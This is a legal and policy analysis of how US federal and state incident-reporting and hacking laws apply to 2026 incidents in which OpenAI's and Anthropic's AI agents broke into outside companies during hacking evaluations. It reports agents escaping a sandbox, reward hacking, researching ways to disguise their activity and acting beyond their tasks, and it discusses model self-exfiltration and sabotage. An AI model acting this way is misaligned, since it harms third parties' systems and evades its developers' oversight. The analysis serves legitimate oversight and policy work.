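Harmful output can also become a cyber incident through its effects. If a model that helps run a water plant sends the wrong command to a pump, it jeopardises infrastructure that computers control. PPD-41 probably still does not apply to output that only people read.

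Staff at NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, have proposed a similar boundary. Their workshop slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), separate attacks on AI systems from "AI-induced incidents", in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm. Examples of malfunction include false answers, flattery that encourages users' delusions or self-harm, and reward hacking, which means gaming a test or target instead of doing the task. Raunak and Cihon planned separate guidance for each category.

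Raunak and Cihon's proposed categories do not match PPD-41. The Hugging Face intrusion was AI-induced in their terms because it resulted from reward hacking, but it was also clearly a cyber incident. A dangerous capability that has not harmed anyone fits neither of their categories, because an AI-induced incident requires harm.

### When is an incident significant?

PPD-41 assigns lead agencies and coordinating bodies only for significant cyber incidents. Harmful output that compromises no computer is not a cyber incident, so it cannot qualify as a significant one, however many people it hurts.

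The Hugging Face intrusion probably did not meet the test. The agents took a limited amount of data, and the company found no tampering with the models that its users download. Because the test is *likely* harm, officials could reasonably have concluded otherwise in the first hours, before Hugging Face had ruled out tampering that might have spread to its users.

A smaller intrusion might qualify because of who the victim is. PPD-41's test includes harm to foreign relations, and the Cyber Response Group's remit covers incidents that affect US "interests abroad". If an American company's AI agent enters an ally's health portal, as happened in Australia, the intrusion could meet the threshold because of the diplomatic damage, even if the agent took little.

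Officials could also consider several incidents together, since the test applies to a group of related incidents as well as to a single one. PPD-41 does not define "related", but intrusions by one developer's agents over a single summer are obviously connected, particularly if they involved the same models or the same faulty tests. Harm to public confidence may be easier to demonstrate for the series than for any one intrusion. Agents' copying of public data would count only if it was itself a cyber incident.

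If a model copies its private weights outside the developer's control and can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, the incident would probably count as significant because it would be likely to harm national security, whereas a weak model's escape would not. Sabotage within a developer's network is unlikely to be significant unless the damage reaches customers, for instance through corrupted software that the developer ships.

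PPD-41's definition of a significant cyber incident does not specify who decides whether an incident is significant. The federal reporting law discussed below has an almost identical definition, but it gives that decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

An incident on a federal network can count as a significant cyber incident without anyone separately showing that it is likely to harm the country. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which governs agencies' information security, has its own category of "major incident", and agencies follow guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in deciding what belongs in it. According to the White House, a cyber incident that meets that threshold is automatically a significant cyber incident under the annex, and agencies must manage it under PPD-41.

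A model-caused incident could therefore most easily bring in the lead agencies if it happened on a federal network. An agent's access to a large federal database of personal records would be an obvious candidate, depending on OMB's current criteria, but access to the public data at the SEC and the Census Bureau would not. Stosz said that agents had also probed sites belonging to the Navy and OMB, though Transluce could not clearly link that activity to OpenAI.

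The automatic route starts with a *cyber incident*, so it does not apply when a federal agency's chatbot gives citizens harmful advice. It also does not create a Cyber UCG by itself; that still requires one of the triggers in PPD-41.

### Who has to report under federal law?

PPD-41 requires the Justice Department and Homeland Security to keep their contact details public so that victims know whom to call, but it does not require victims to call. Federal civilian agencies must report incidents under other rules. The main federal requirement for private companies will come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), but it will not take effect until CISA finishes the implementing rule.

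CISA proposed the CIRCIA rule in April 2024 and gathered more views at town halls in June 2026 (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). The agency then missed a September target and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and the contents of the final version remained unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The details of CIRCIA below come from the proposal, which CISA may have changed in response to complaints about its scope and cost.

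In the meantime, CISA encourages companies to report voluntarily. On the new form it released on 9 November, companies state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or insider threats, and record the adversary's actions using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. A victim of an AI agent could fill in much of this, since agents use many of the same methods, but the form is written for incidents that have an adversary.

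CIRCIA defines a cyber incident more narrowly than PPD-41 does. The incident must actually jeopardise information or a system, so near misses do not count, and it must do so without lawful authority. Only "covered entities" have to report. Under the proposal, these are generally companies that are too large to count as small businesses and are in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include information technology.

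They would have 72 hours to report a *substantial* incident. The Federal Register notice describes four kinds of impact that would make an incident substantial:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability;
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of operations;
- a disruption of business or industrial activity;
- unauthorised access that comes through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider.

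Incidents with these impacts would count "regardless of cause", which includes incidents caused by AI agents. CISA may not have had AI agents in mind, since its explanation of the phrase is mostly about methods of attack, such as ransomware and previously unknown software flaws.

"Without lawful authority" need not be an obstacle either, because it concerns permission, not motive, and Hugging Face never permitted OpenAI's agents to enter its systems. CISA would also require a report when the cause is still unknown, provided the victim reasonably believes the activity may have been unauthorised. A victim would therefore not have to establish whether a person was behind an intrusion before the 72-hour reporting period began. This would have fitted Hugging Face's situation, since it at first thought it was dealing with a human attacker. Its loss was probably substantial too, since CISA gives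 even brief access to privileged credentials as a possible example of a substantial loss.

CIRCIA would require only the victim to report, because the U.S. Code requires a covered entity to report an incident that it "experiences". CISA applies the same logic to service providers, which would have to report harm to their customers only if they were covered entities and suffered a substantial impact themselves. A developer would therefore have no duty to report an intrusion just because its model carried it out. It might have to report as a victim if its model copied private weights to outside servers, because CISA would typically treat a meaningful theft of data as substantial.

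One exclusion that could matter for developers would remove the duty to report an incident that an entity causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner or operator, such as an authorised simulated attack that goes wrong. A developer whose agents bring down one of its internal services after it asks them to attack practice targets could argue that the exclusion applies. The argument is much weaker when the agents damage someone else's systems. CISA would extend the exclusion to customers harmed when a cloud provider's authorised test of its own systems goes wrong, but Hugging Face's systems did not belong to OpenAI, and Hugging Face had not requested a test.

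### What must developers report to California and New York?

A California state law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), so it was in force throughout the incidents described above.

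*California SB 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which is broadly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No injury is required when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

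The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so deception was the only ground on which OpenAI could have been required to report it. During a test of hacking ability, the agents got around the sandbox and researched ways to disguise their activity. The test was not obviously designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. It is debatable whether the agents deceived the company and whether catastrophic risk rose materially.

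The public may not learn how OpenAI answered those questions, because California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law. The state must start publishing annual anonymised summaries of the reports by 1 January 2027.

SB 53 also partly covers dangerous capabilities that have not yet caused harm. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. These summaries could alert the state to a capability before the model is released, but only if the developer's assessment covered it.

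The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that New York was still considering its own law when California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it required no reports in 2026. Large developers will then have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Amendments brought the act closer to California's, so it will probably cover much the same cases, but with a shorter reporting deadline.

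| Case | CIRCIA, if the final rule follows the proposal | SB 53, and probably the RAISE Act from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into an outside company | Victim reports, if it is a covered entity and the impact is substantial | Developer reports only if injury or catastrophic harm follows, or if the deception ground applies |
| Agent takes public data against a site's rules | No report | No report |
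| Model copies itself to outside servers | Developer probably reports the loss of private weights; a host reports a substantial break-in | Developer reports only if injury or catastrophic harm follows, or if the deception ground applies |
| Model deceives or sabotages inside its developer's network | Developer reports substantial sabotage, unless the good-faith exclusion applies; no report of deception alone | Developer reports deception that materially raises catastrophic risk; sabotage alone only if it leads to injury or catastrophic harm |
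| Dangerous capability or harmful output, no computer compromised | No report | No incident report for a capability alone; developer reports output that causes catastrophic harm |

None of these reports has to go to the victim. If a developer discovered its agents inside another company's systems, any report it had to make would go to a state office. The victim would report separately to CISA, but only if it had noticed the intrusion. California may pass a developer's report to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require it to.

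## What is left for threat response if nobody meant to attack?

Most threat response tasks remain when nobody meant to attack. Investigators still have to collect evidence, find other victims and help stop the activity, although much of what they need is in the developer's records rather than the victim's. The Justice Department has a weaker claim to lead the work. PPD-41 gives it the lead because a foreign state might be involved, and the main federal hacking law requires an intent that may be absent when an AI agent breaks into a network by itself.

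### Before and after the source becomes clear

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had breached its systems, and OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. During those four days, federal responders had good reason to treat the intrusion as an attack, since a foreign intelligence service might have done the same things. If responders had wrongly assumed an accident, a real attacker would have gained time to hide and destroy evidence. Wrongly assuming an attack does less harm, as long as nobody publicly accuses a foreign government.

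All of the threat response line therefore applies in this first phase. The FBI could have asked the outside services who controlled the accounts the AI agents used, and traced the server name that Hugging Face found in its investigation. Either step might have led to OpenAI before 20 July. There is no public record of whether the FBI tried either.

The argument for an FBI lead weakens once a developer turns out to be the source, but the developer's announcement should not be enough to end the first phase. An employee could have secretly told the agents to attack, or an outsider could have planted instructions on a web page the agents read. Somebody has to examine the agents' instructions and the records of who had access to them before ruling out either possibility. The FBI has experience of such work, so it makes sense for the bureau to keep the lead until that check is complete. PPD-41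 has no rule for what happens afterwards.

### How each task changes

The White House's list of threat response tasks does not mention a threat actor. It refers to attribution, "threat pursuit" and "the immediate threat", and this wording could cover a threat that is a running program.

| Task in PPD-41 | What it involves once a developer is the known source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate at the affected entity's site | Establishing what the agents did there; the reasons are in the developer's records | Survives, but is no longer sufficient |
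| Collect evidence and intelligence | Preserving the agents' records, their instructions and a copy of the model | Survives |
| Provide attribution | Identifying the model, the run and the responsible operator | Changes its meaning |
| Link related incidents | Comparing models, test designs and safeguards | Survives, with different clues |
| Identify additional affected entities | Searching the developer's records for other targets | Survives |
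| Find opportunities for pursuit and disruption | Getting a known company to stop a process | Pursuit lapses; disruption changes its meaning |
| Mitigate the immediate threat | Blocking access and confirming that every copy has stopped | Survives |
| Share information with asset response | Passing on what the agents exploited and took | Survives unchanged |

Investigators could learn from Hugging Face's logs which commands the agents ran, but not that the agents were trying to pass a test. METR learned that from OpenAI's records. PPD-41 provides for investigative work "at the affected entity's site", so investigators would need the developer's consent or some legal process to work at its site, unless the developer was also an affected entity.

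Collecting evidence can conflict with stopping the model. OpenAI ended all use of the main model involved. It also restricted researchers' access to the model, according to *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the US law firm Alston & Bird. That reduced the danger, but investigators might want to run the model again under controlled conditions to see what triggers the behaviour. They would need the developer to keep a secure copy.

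Attribution normally ends with the name of a group or a government. After an incident caused by a model, investigators need to identify the model, the run (one particular use of the model, with its own instructions, tools and safeguards) and the operator responsible for that run. The model's name is not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale to the public, so a customer or a criminal could have been using it. The run is the best evidence of whether anybody asked for the intrusion, and the operator can end it. If the operator is a customer rather than the developer, investigators may need records from both.

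Even the first of these can be uncertain. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, an anonymous source said in July that three OpenAI models had taken part, and that one of them was misaligned and had not gone through some of the usual training. OpenAI's technical report in August named two models. An investigator deciding which models to switch off would have had to see the company's records before relying on either account.

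Investigators often link attacks by people through shared tools and methods. These are weaker clues with AI agents because unrelated operators may be using the same model. A shared flaw in a test may reveal more. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, warned against conflating the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents with one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The firm noted that all three happened during evaluations, but under materially different circumstances and with different control failures, so treating them as one problem would lead to the wrong fixes.

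The search for further victims may depend almost entirely on the developer. *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), says that Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing transcripts of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure, and that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. The FBI could not have learned of those two breaches from victims' reports.

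Pursuit has little meaning when the source is a company with a known address. Disruption usually involves seizing servers or arresting people, but here it would mostly mean persuading the company to end a run, which PPD-41 provides no power to order. If a model had copied itself to rented servers around the world, however, investigators would have to find and seize those machines much as they do with a criminal network, though there might be nobody to arrest.

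Mitigating the immediate threat changes least. Somebody still has to cancel stolen credentials and close the accounts the intruder uses, whatever its motives. With an AI model, somebody also has to check the developer's assurance that the model has stopped. Even an honest assurance can be wrong. OpenAI, for example, at first missed one version of its research model.

### What intent does the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require?

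The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It makes several kinds of conduct criminal, and the required state of mind differs between them:

- **Obtaining information:** intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it.
- **Entering a government computer:** intentionally accessing a federal agency's non-public computer without authorisation, in the wording that Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* reproduces. Reading an agency's public website would not qualify.
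- **Fraud:** knowingly accessing a computer without authorisation, with intent to defraud.
- **Causing damage with code:** knowingly transmitting a program or command and intentionally causing damage.
- **Causing damage through access:** intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage.

None of these offences requires malice, and only the fraud offence requires an aim of gain. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* found nearly all the elements of the crime in OpenAI's own announcement. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise concluded that the conduct would probably fall under the CFAA if a person had done it. But the law punishes people and companies, and no person at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. Staff intended the agents to attack practice targets, but had put them in a sandbox to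 keep them away from everyone else's systems.

One answer is to count the agents' own purpose as intent. Above the Law cites a white paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that legal intent should depend on how a system functions rather than whether it has a mind. This fits METR's finding that agents recognised the attack was outside their tasks and joined it anyway. But it would establish only that the agents acted intentionally, and a prosecutor would still have to explain why their intent should be attributed to OpenAI. Cohen and colleagues also point out that no court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

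The nearest appellate ruling is on a different question, who "accesses" a website when a user directs an AI agent. On 5 August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity, an AI company whose browser shopped on Amazon with passwords that customers had supplied. The court found that the user accesses the website, at least where the traffic runs through the user's computer (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that liability might therefore depend on whether the user's device or the AI system communicates with the target.

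This would be little help to OpenAI. It launched the agents itself, in its own test environment, so no customer could count as the person gaining access. The ruling does not help a prosecutor much either. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* observed that the ruling dealt with agents acting for human users, not with fully autonomous models. Perplexity's customers wanted the agent to visit Amazon, but nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

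### Could prosecutors still reach the company or its staff?

Cohen and colleagues see a plausible case based on recklessness. They argue that a company takes a known risk when it switches off a capable model's safeguards, asks it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. But the offence requires intentional access as well as reckless damage, so it does not cover a company that was only reckless about access because it carelessly let an agent out.

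Their two precedents share a limitation, which is that both defendants intended the access, whether or not they intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who had written a self-replicating program to spread between computers. It spread across a network and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that Porsche had meant to make but that caused unintended damage to a car.

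Evidence that a company foresaw an intrusion could narrow this gap. The test that OpenAI's agents were taking used ExploitGym, a public benchmark of hacking tasks. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the paper introducing the benchmark, written partly by people at OpenAI, appeared on 11 May and described agents looking for weaknesses other than the ones they were supposed to exploit. In those trials GPT-5.5 captured 210 "flags", the tokens that prove a successful exploit, but 90 did not count because it had used a different vulnerability. Exploiting the wrong flaw in a practice target is very different from breaking into another company, so the paper is modest evidence of what OpenAI expected in July.

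The warnings OpenAI had from May onwards are stronger evidence, particularly because it resumed testing after its agents had taken over an internal service. Above the Law argues that the test still lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness, because removing safeguards is standard when measuring a model's hacking ability and OpenAI had tried to contain the agents. That argument was easier to make in July, before OpenAI published the full list of warnings in August.

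Prosecutors could avoid the argument about recklessness by arguing knowledge instead. Alston & Bird points to wilful blindness, a doctrine under which courts treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. The firm distinguishes a user who orders a hack, a user who gives vague instructions to an agent with known hacking abilities, and an agent that does something nobody anticipated. It considers criminal intent hardest to prove in the last case, but adds that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. OpenAI did monitor its agents, though, and its staff seem to have misjudged the alerts rather than deliberately avoided seeing them.

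If a developer learned that its agent was inside someone else's network and left it running, prosecutors could more easily describe the continued access as intentional. This theory does not fit the Hugging Face case on the published facts, because Hugging Face had removed the agents before OpenAI realised they were its own. It could matter in a longer intrusion, and it gives developers a strong legal reason to stop an agent immediately.

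Individual employees are unlikely to be prosecuted. Aiding a crime or conspiring to commit one requires deliberate participation, not just knowledge or passive involvement, as Just Security explains in a discussion of generative AI and criminal law. An engineer who chose a weak sandbox would not meet that standard.

Staff could be more directly exposed to criminal liability for what they did afterwards. It is a crime to lie to federal investigators or to destroy records to obstruct them, even if the original intrusion was not a crime. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI did either. In a civil suit, California alleges that the company ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety measures, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper's account of an NBC News report. The state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators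 that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 test incidents, of which it had made 27 public. These allegations are untested, and failing to publish an incident is different from hiding it from investigators.

The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. One of its examples is using AI agents to take data unlawfully for a later "criminal or unlawful purpose". OpenAI's agents had no such later purpose as far as anyone knows. The order does not change the offences, so prosecutors must still prove the intent that the law requires.

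The uncertainty affects what the FBI can do during an incident. A federal grand jury can demand records even just to make sure nobody broke the law, but a search warrant requires probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face easily meets that standard while its source is unknown. Once the evidence points to an accident, the FBI may have to depend more on the developer's cooperation, just when it most needs the developer's records.

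Civil law is a more likely way to hold a developer responsible. The CFAA lets victims sue only over violations of the act, so they would face the same problem of intent. State law poses fewer obstacles. Alston & Bird notes that California generally bars defendants from escaping civil liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Alabama is investigating OpenAI under the state's consumer protection laws. None of these lawsuits or investigations would give federal responders any power during an incident.

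### The developer's conflicting roles

A developer whose model has broken into another company may be the suspect, the holder of most of the evidence and the only party able to stop the model. Investigators normally avoid warning suspects or letting them search their own computers for evidence. After a model-caused incident, investigators may have to warn the developer and let it search its own computers within hours, because any delay gives the model more time to act.

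OpenAI held all of these roles in July. A spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities and had been transparent about its findings, according to Business Standard. OpenAI was also running its own investigation alongside Hugging Face, and the victim relied on OpenAI to explain the attack. An outsider would have found it hard to tell if OpenAI had left something out, though none of this suggests bad faith.

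Lawyers' advice to developers shows how the roles conflict. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording every decision about safeguards in advance, because a documented risk analysis can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. These records would also help investigators, but the people writing them would know that a prosecutor might read them. After an incident, the company cannot withhold its records on the ground that they incriminate it. But employees can decline to answer questions about their own conduct, and they may be the only people who understand the system well enough to shut it down safely.

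The conflict also affects which incidents the government hears about. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has pointed out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than those confined to their own systems (*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security, 2026). Fear of prosecution gives companies another reason to stay silent, especially if the victim hasn't noticed anything.

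PPD-41 was not written for a suspect that is also a victim. OpenAI was an affected entity because its agents had damaged its internal systems. The government would therefore defer to OpenAI on telling other companies, as it would to any victim, even though some of those companies might be victims of OpenAI's agents. The directive says only that the government will "generally" defer, and it allows public statements when the government has a significant interest in making them.

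Having separate agencies for threat and asset response helps a little, because a developer might speak more openly to CISA about containment than to the FBI about fault. But PPD-41 directs the agencies to share information, so the developer's lawyers would have to assume that anything CISA learned could reach investigators.

State officials have been less hesitant about treating OpenAI as a suspect. The attorneys general who wrote to it in August demanded that it stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that it could do such testing "in a controlled and responsible way", Reuters reported. That demand was reasonable after the event, but a government that began with threats during an intrusion could end up talking to the company's lawyers instead of its engineers.

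### Who, if anyone, is the threat actor?

Commentators have blamed the 2026 incidents on the models, the developers or simple error. For PPD-41's purposes, the best way to choose between these explanations is to ask what responders could do with each.

The agents' deliberate behaviour gives some support to treating the model as the threat actor, and defenders could usefully catalogue such behaviour as they do for hacking groups. But nobody can charge or sanction a model, and a public accusation will not deter it. The model was also not a single actor with one purpose, since many of the agents that were communicating with each other never joined the attack.

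Some critics also see the idea as a convenient excuse. Hendrix (2026) writes in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that many observers regarded OpenAI's description of an "unprecedented cyber incident" as an attempt to shift blame from its executives and engineers to its AI. Klonick (2026) argued in Lawfare that the real lesson was that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong solutions, not that AI had gone rogue. Their objection is persuasive about blame, but the agents' behaviour is no less important to the people trying to stop them.

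The developer is a more practical candidate because it has an address, records and control over the model. It also made the decisions that created the risk. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and give the group behind it a formal designation. The comparison shows how severe the intrusion was, but KQED had asked him to imagine a state that acted intentionally. If OpenAI did not intend the intrusion, the comparison does not support calling it a threat actor.

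The label could also be counterproductive. OpenAI and Anthropic both came forward about their agents' intrusions. If disclosure meant being listed as a hostile actor, the next developer would have a reason to look less carefully for intrusions by its own agents.

The known facts best fit the view that there was no threat actor. "No human directed this intrusion," CNAS wrote of the Hugging Face case, and Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) attributed Anthropic's incidents to human error. The danger is that responders would hear "accident" and relax, even though an AI agent may look for another way in when one is closed. Responders would need to defend against the agents as they would against a skilled intruder, and treat the developer as the operator responsible for stopping them. They should abandon that approach if they find that a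 person ordered the intrusion.

### The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force

The Justice Department has since set up a body for AI cases, but mainly for those with a threat actor. Attorney General Todd Blanche created the Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October 2026, which the department announced on 5 November. The Trump administration refers to AI as "super intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. Senior officials Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead the task force, and its members include the FBI, the National Security Division and the Criminal Division.

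The task force is meant to protect American leadership in AI from misuse. Blanche's memorandum names foreign states and the groups they sponsor, transnational criminal organisations, and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct", according to National Law Review. The task force will organise the department's civil and criminal enforcement, keep investigations from overlapping, recommend priorities and act as the main contact for the White House's Super Intelligence Force. It will also coordinate civil litigation, write guidance on prosecutions and companies' compliance measures, and advise on legislation.

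These functions do not include responding to an incident in progress, and the list of wrongdoers does not include a model that acts against its developer's wishes. "Other unlawful conduct" by a corporate actor could cover a developer, but only if the developer had broken a law, which again raises the problem of intent.

Weiss came closer to the subject in the department's announcement. He said the department had a responsibility to strengthen regular reporting on AI risks and to ensure that companies have internal controls "so that SI technology behaves as intended", according to J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That describes the failure at OpenAI quite well, but so far the department has only stated its aims and has not publicly explained how it would enforce them. The compliance guidance could fill some of the gap by specifying which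 controls prosecutors expect and whether prompt disclosure would count in a developer's favour.

The task force might also help with coordination inside the department. When it asks, prosecutors must notify it when they open AI-related investigations and before they bring charges or settle a case. National Law Review expects this to slow investigations. ExecutiveGov reports that prosecutors can skip the notification in urgent situations, such as an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence. An agent that has not been contained could easily involve both.

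The task force also absorbed the staff and open matters of an AI task force that the department created in January to challenge state AI regulations, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. State laws and state attorneys general have so far produced much of the public pressure on OpenAI to explain what its agents did.

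## What can asset response do, and whose systems does it cover?

Asset response can do nearly all of its work after a model-caused incident, because it starts from a damaged system and doesn't require a culprit. Of PPD-41's three lines, it is the least impaired when nobody intended an attack. Its main limit is whose systems it covers. CISA helps affected entities that accept its help, but it can give orders only to federal civilian agencies. It cannot make a developer correct a model or switch it off, and repairing a victim's network doesn't change the model that broke in.

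### What the tasks involve

The table applies the tasks the White House listed in 2016 to the two organisations in a typical case, the victim and the developer.

| Task in PPD-41 | For the victim | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help to protect assets and reduce the impact | Removing the agents, replacing stolen credentials, rebuilding machines | The same help, if the developer's own systems are also damaged |
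| Mitigating vulnerabilities | Patching the flaws the agents used | Closing gaps in the sandbox, which leaves the model unchanged |
| Finding others at risk | Warning organisations that run the same software | Searching its records for the agents' other targets |
| Judging risks to the sector or region, including cascading effects | Working out who depends on the victim | Working out who depends on the model, in case the developer has to turn it off |
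| Guidance on using federal resources to speed recovery | Unchanged | Could help bring back the model that did the damage |

The entries in the victim's column would be the same after a criminal attack. Hugging Face finished its clean-up without knowing why the agents had entered its systems and, as far as anyone knows, without help from CISA. A small hospital or water company might not have the staff for such a clean-up.

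Finding others at risk can be a much bigger job than helping the first victim. The FBI's November alert about ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool built on language models, mentions a compromise affecting customers of a cloud backup service. The compromise led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts, according to The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026). People operate ARTEX, but an AI agent acting by itself could follow the same connections from one organisation to the next.

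Cascading effects could come from the response as well as the intrusion. If hospitals, banks and agencies have built services on the misbehaving model, switching it off will stop the intrusion but also cut off those customers. OpenAI avoided this problem in July because the model it withdrew was for internal research. With a commercial model, someone would have to weigh the harm from the agents against the harm from the shutdown. CISA is reasonably well placed to advise on this, since PPD-41 makes Homeland Security responsible for the information technology sector as well as for asset response.

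### Is the developer's model an asset or the source of the harm?

A developer's model can be both an asset and the thing that asset needs protection from. Under PPD-41, responders help affected entities "protect their assets", but the directive does not define an asset. A model's weights fit any ordinary meaning of the word, since they are valuable information on the developer's computers. If a foreign intelligence service tried to steal them, protecting them would clearly be part of asset response. If the model copies its own weights to an outside server, the weights still need protection, in this case from the model itself.

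One way around this is to treat the weights and the developer's network as assets, and any run that is causing harm as the source of the incident. CISA could then help the developer secure its network and guard the weights, and leave stopping the run to threat response, which is tasked with mitigating "the immediate threat". PPD-41 does not make this distinction, but it does not rule it out either.

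The distinction matters most during recovery. PPD-41 favours a quick return to normal operations, which is usually good for everyone. But a developer's normal operations may include the activity that caused the incident. In early July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests soon after agents had taken over an internal service, and agents reached the internet a day later. If responders had helped OpenAI restore its systems without asking what the agents would do next, they could have made the Hugging Face intrusion more likely.

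A developer whose own systems are unharmed is not an affected entity, so PPD-41 does not promise it technical help, even though it may be the organisation that most needs to act. CISA could still work with the developer on the victims' behalf, but the developer would take part as a source of information, and CISA would not be tasked with examining or correcting the developer's model.

### What can CISA offer, and what can it order?

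CISA needs the victim's consent to provide technical help. An organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion won't ask for that help, and CISA can warn such victims only if somebody tells it who they are.

CISA can also issue two kinds of order under powers that do not come from PPD-41. An emergency directive requires agencies to take specific steps against a particular threat or weakness, usually within days. A binding operational directive sets a continuing requirement. MeriTalk reported on a current example, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets out how agencies should prioritise security updates by risk. Both kinds apply to federal civilian agencies, including systems that contractors run for them, but not to military or intelligence networks or to an AI company's own business.

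Within the civilian government, these orders could help against a misbehaving model. Former officials and security experts told Nextgov/FCW in August that old systems, contractors and agencies' own adoption of AI could all allow an accidental breach. CISA could order agencies to patch the old systems. If the breach came from an AI product the agencies were using, CISA could order them to disconnect it, as it did with SolarWinds' Orion software in 2020.

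Such an order would protect the agencies' networks and might put commercial pressure on the developer. It would not stop the model from running for other customers or in a test unrelated to federal business. The Hugging Face intrusion began in such a test.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The federal government has already dealt with a large incident that had no attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update with a defective file that crashed computers running Microsoft Windows. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes the crash to human error and describes the result as potentially one of the largest IT outages in history.

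Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The disruption was severe because so many of them belonged to organisations that other people depend on. Five US airlines grounded flights, and Delta alone had cancelled more than 5,500 within days (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, 2024). Some bank customers could not reach their accounts. In Phoenix, emergency operators had to write down callers' details by hand, and in Middletown, Ohio, emergency calls did not get through at all (Congressional Research Service, *CrowdStrike IT Outage*, 2024). The Social Security Administration closed its offices for the day (Government Executive, *Biden briefed on CrowdStrike IT outage as multiple federal systems impacted*, 2024). The Washington Times (2024) put businesses' losses at more than $5 billion.

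CISA issued its first alert at 11:30 that morning. CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) said the cause was not malicious, CrowdStrike had already deployed a fix, and customers should follow its guidance. CISA updated the alert until 6 August, mostly with links to new material from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Although no threat actor caused the outage, criminals were exploiting the confusion within hours. CISA warned of phishing emails and a malicious file aimed at CrowdStrike's customers in Latin America.

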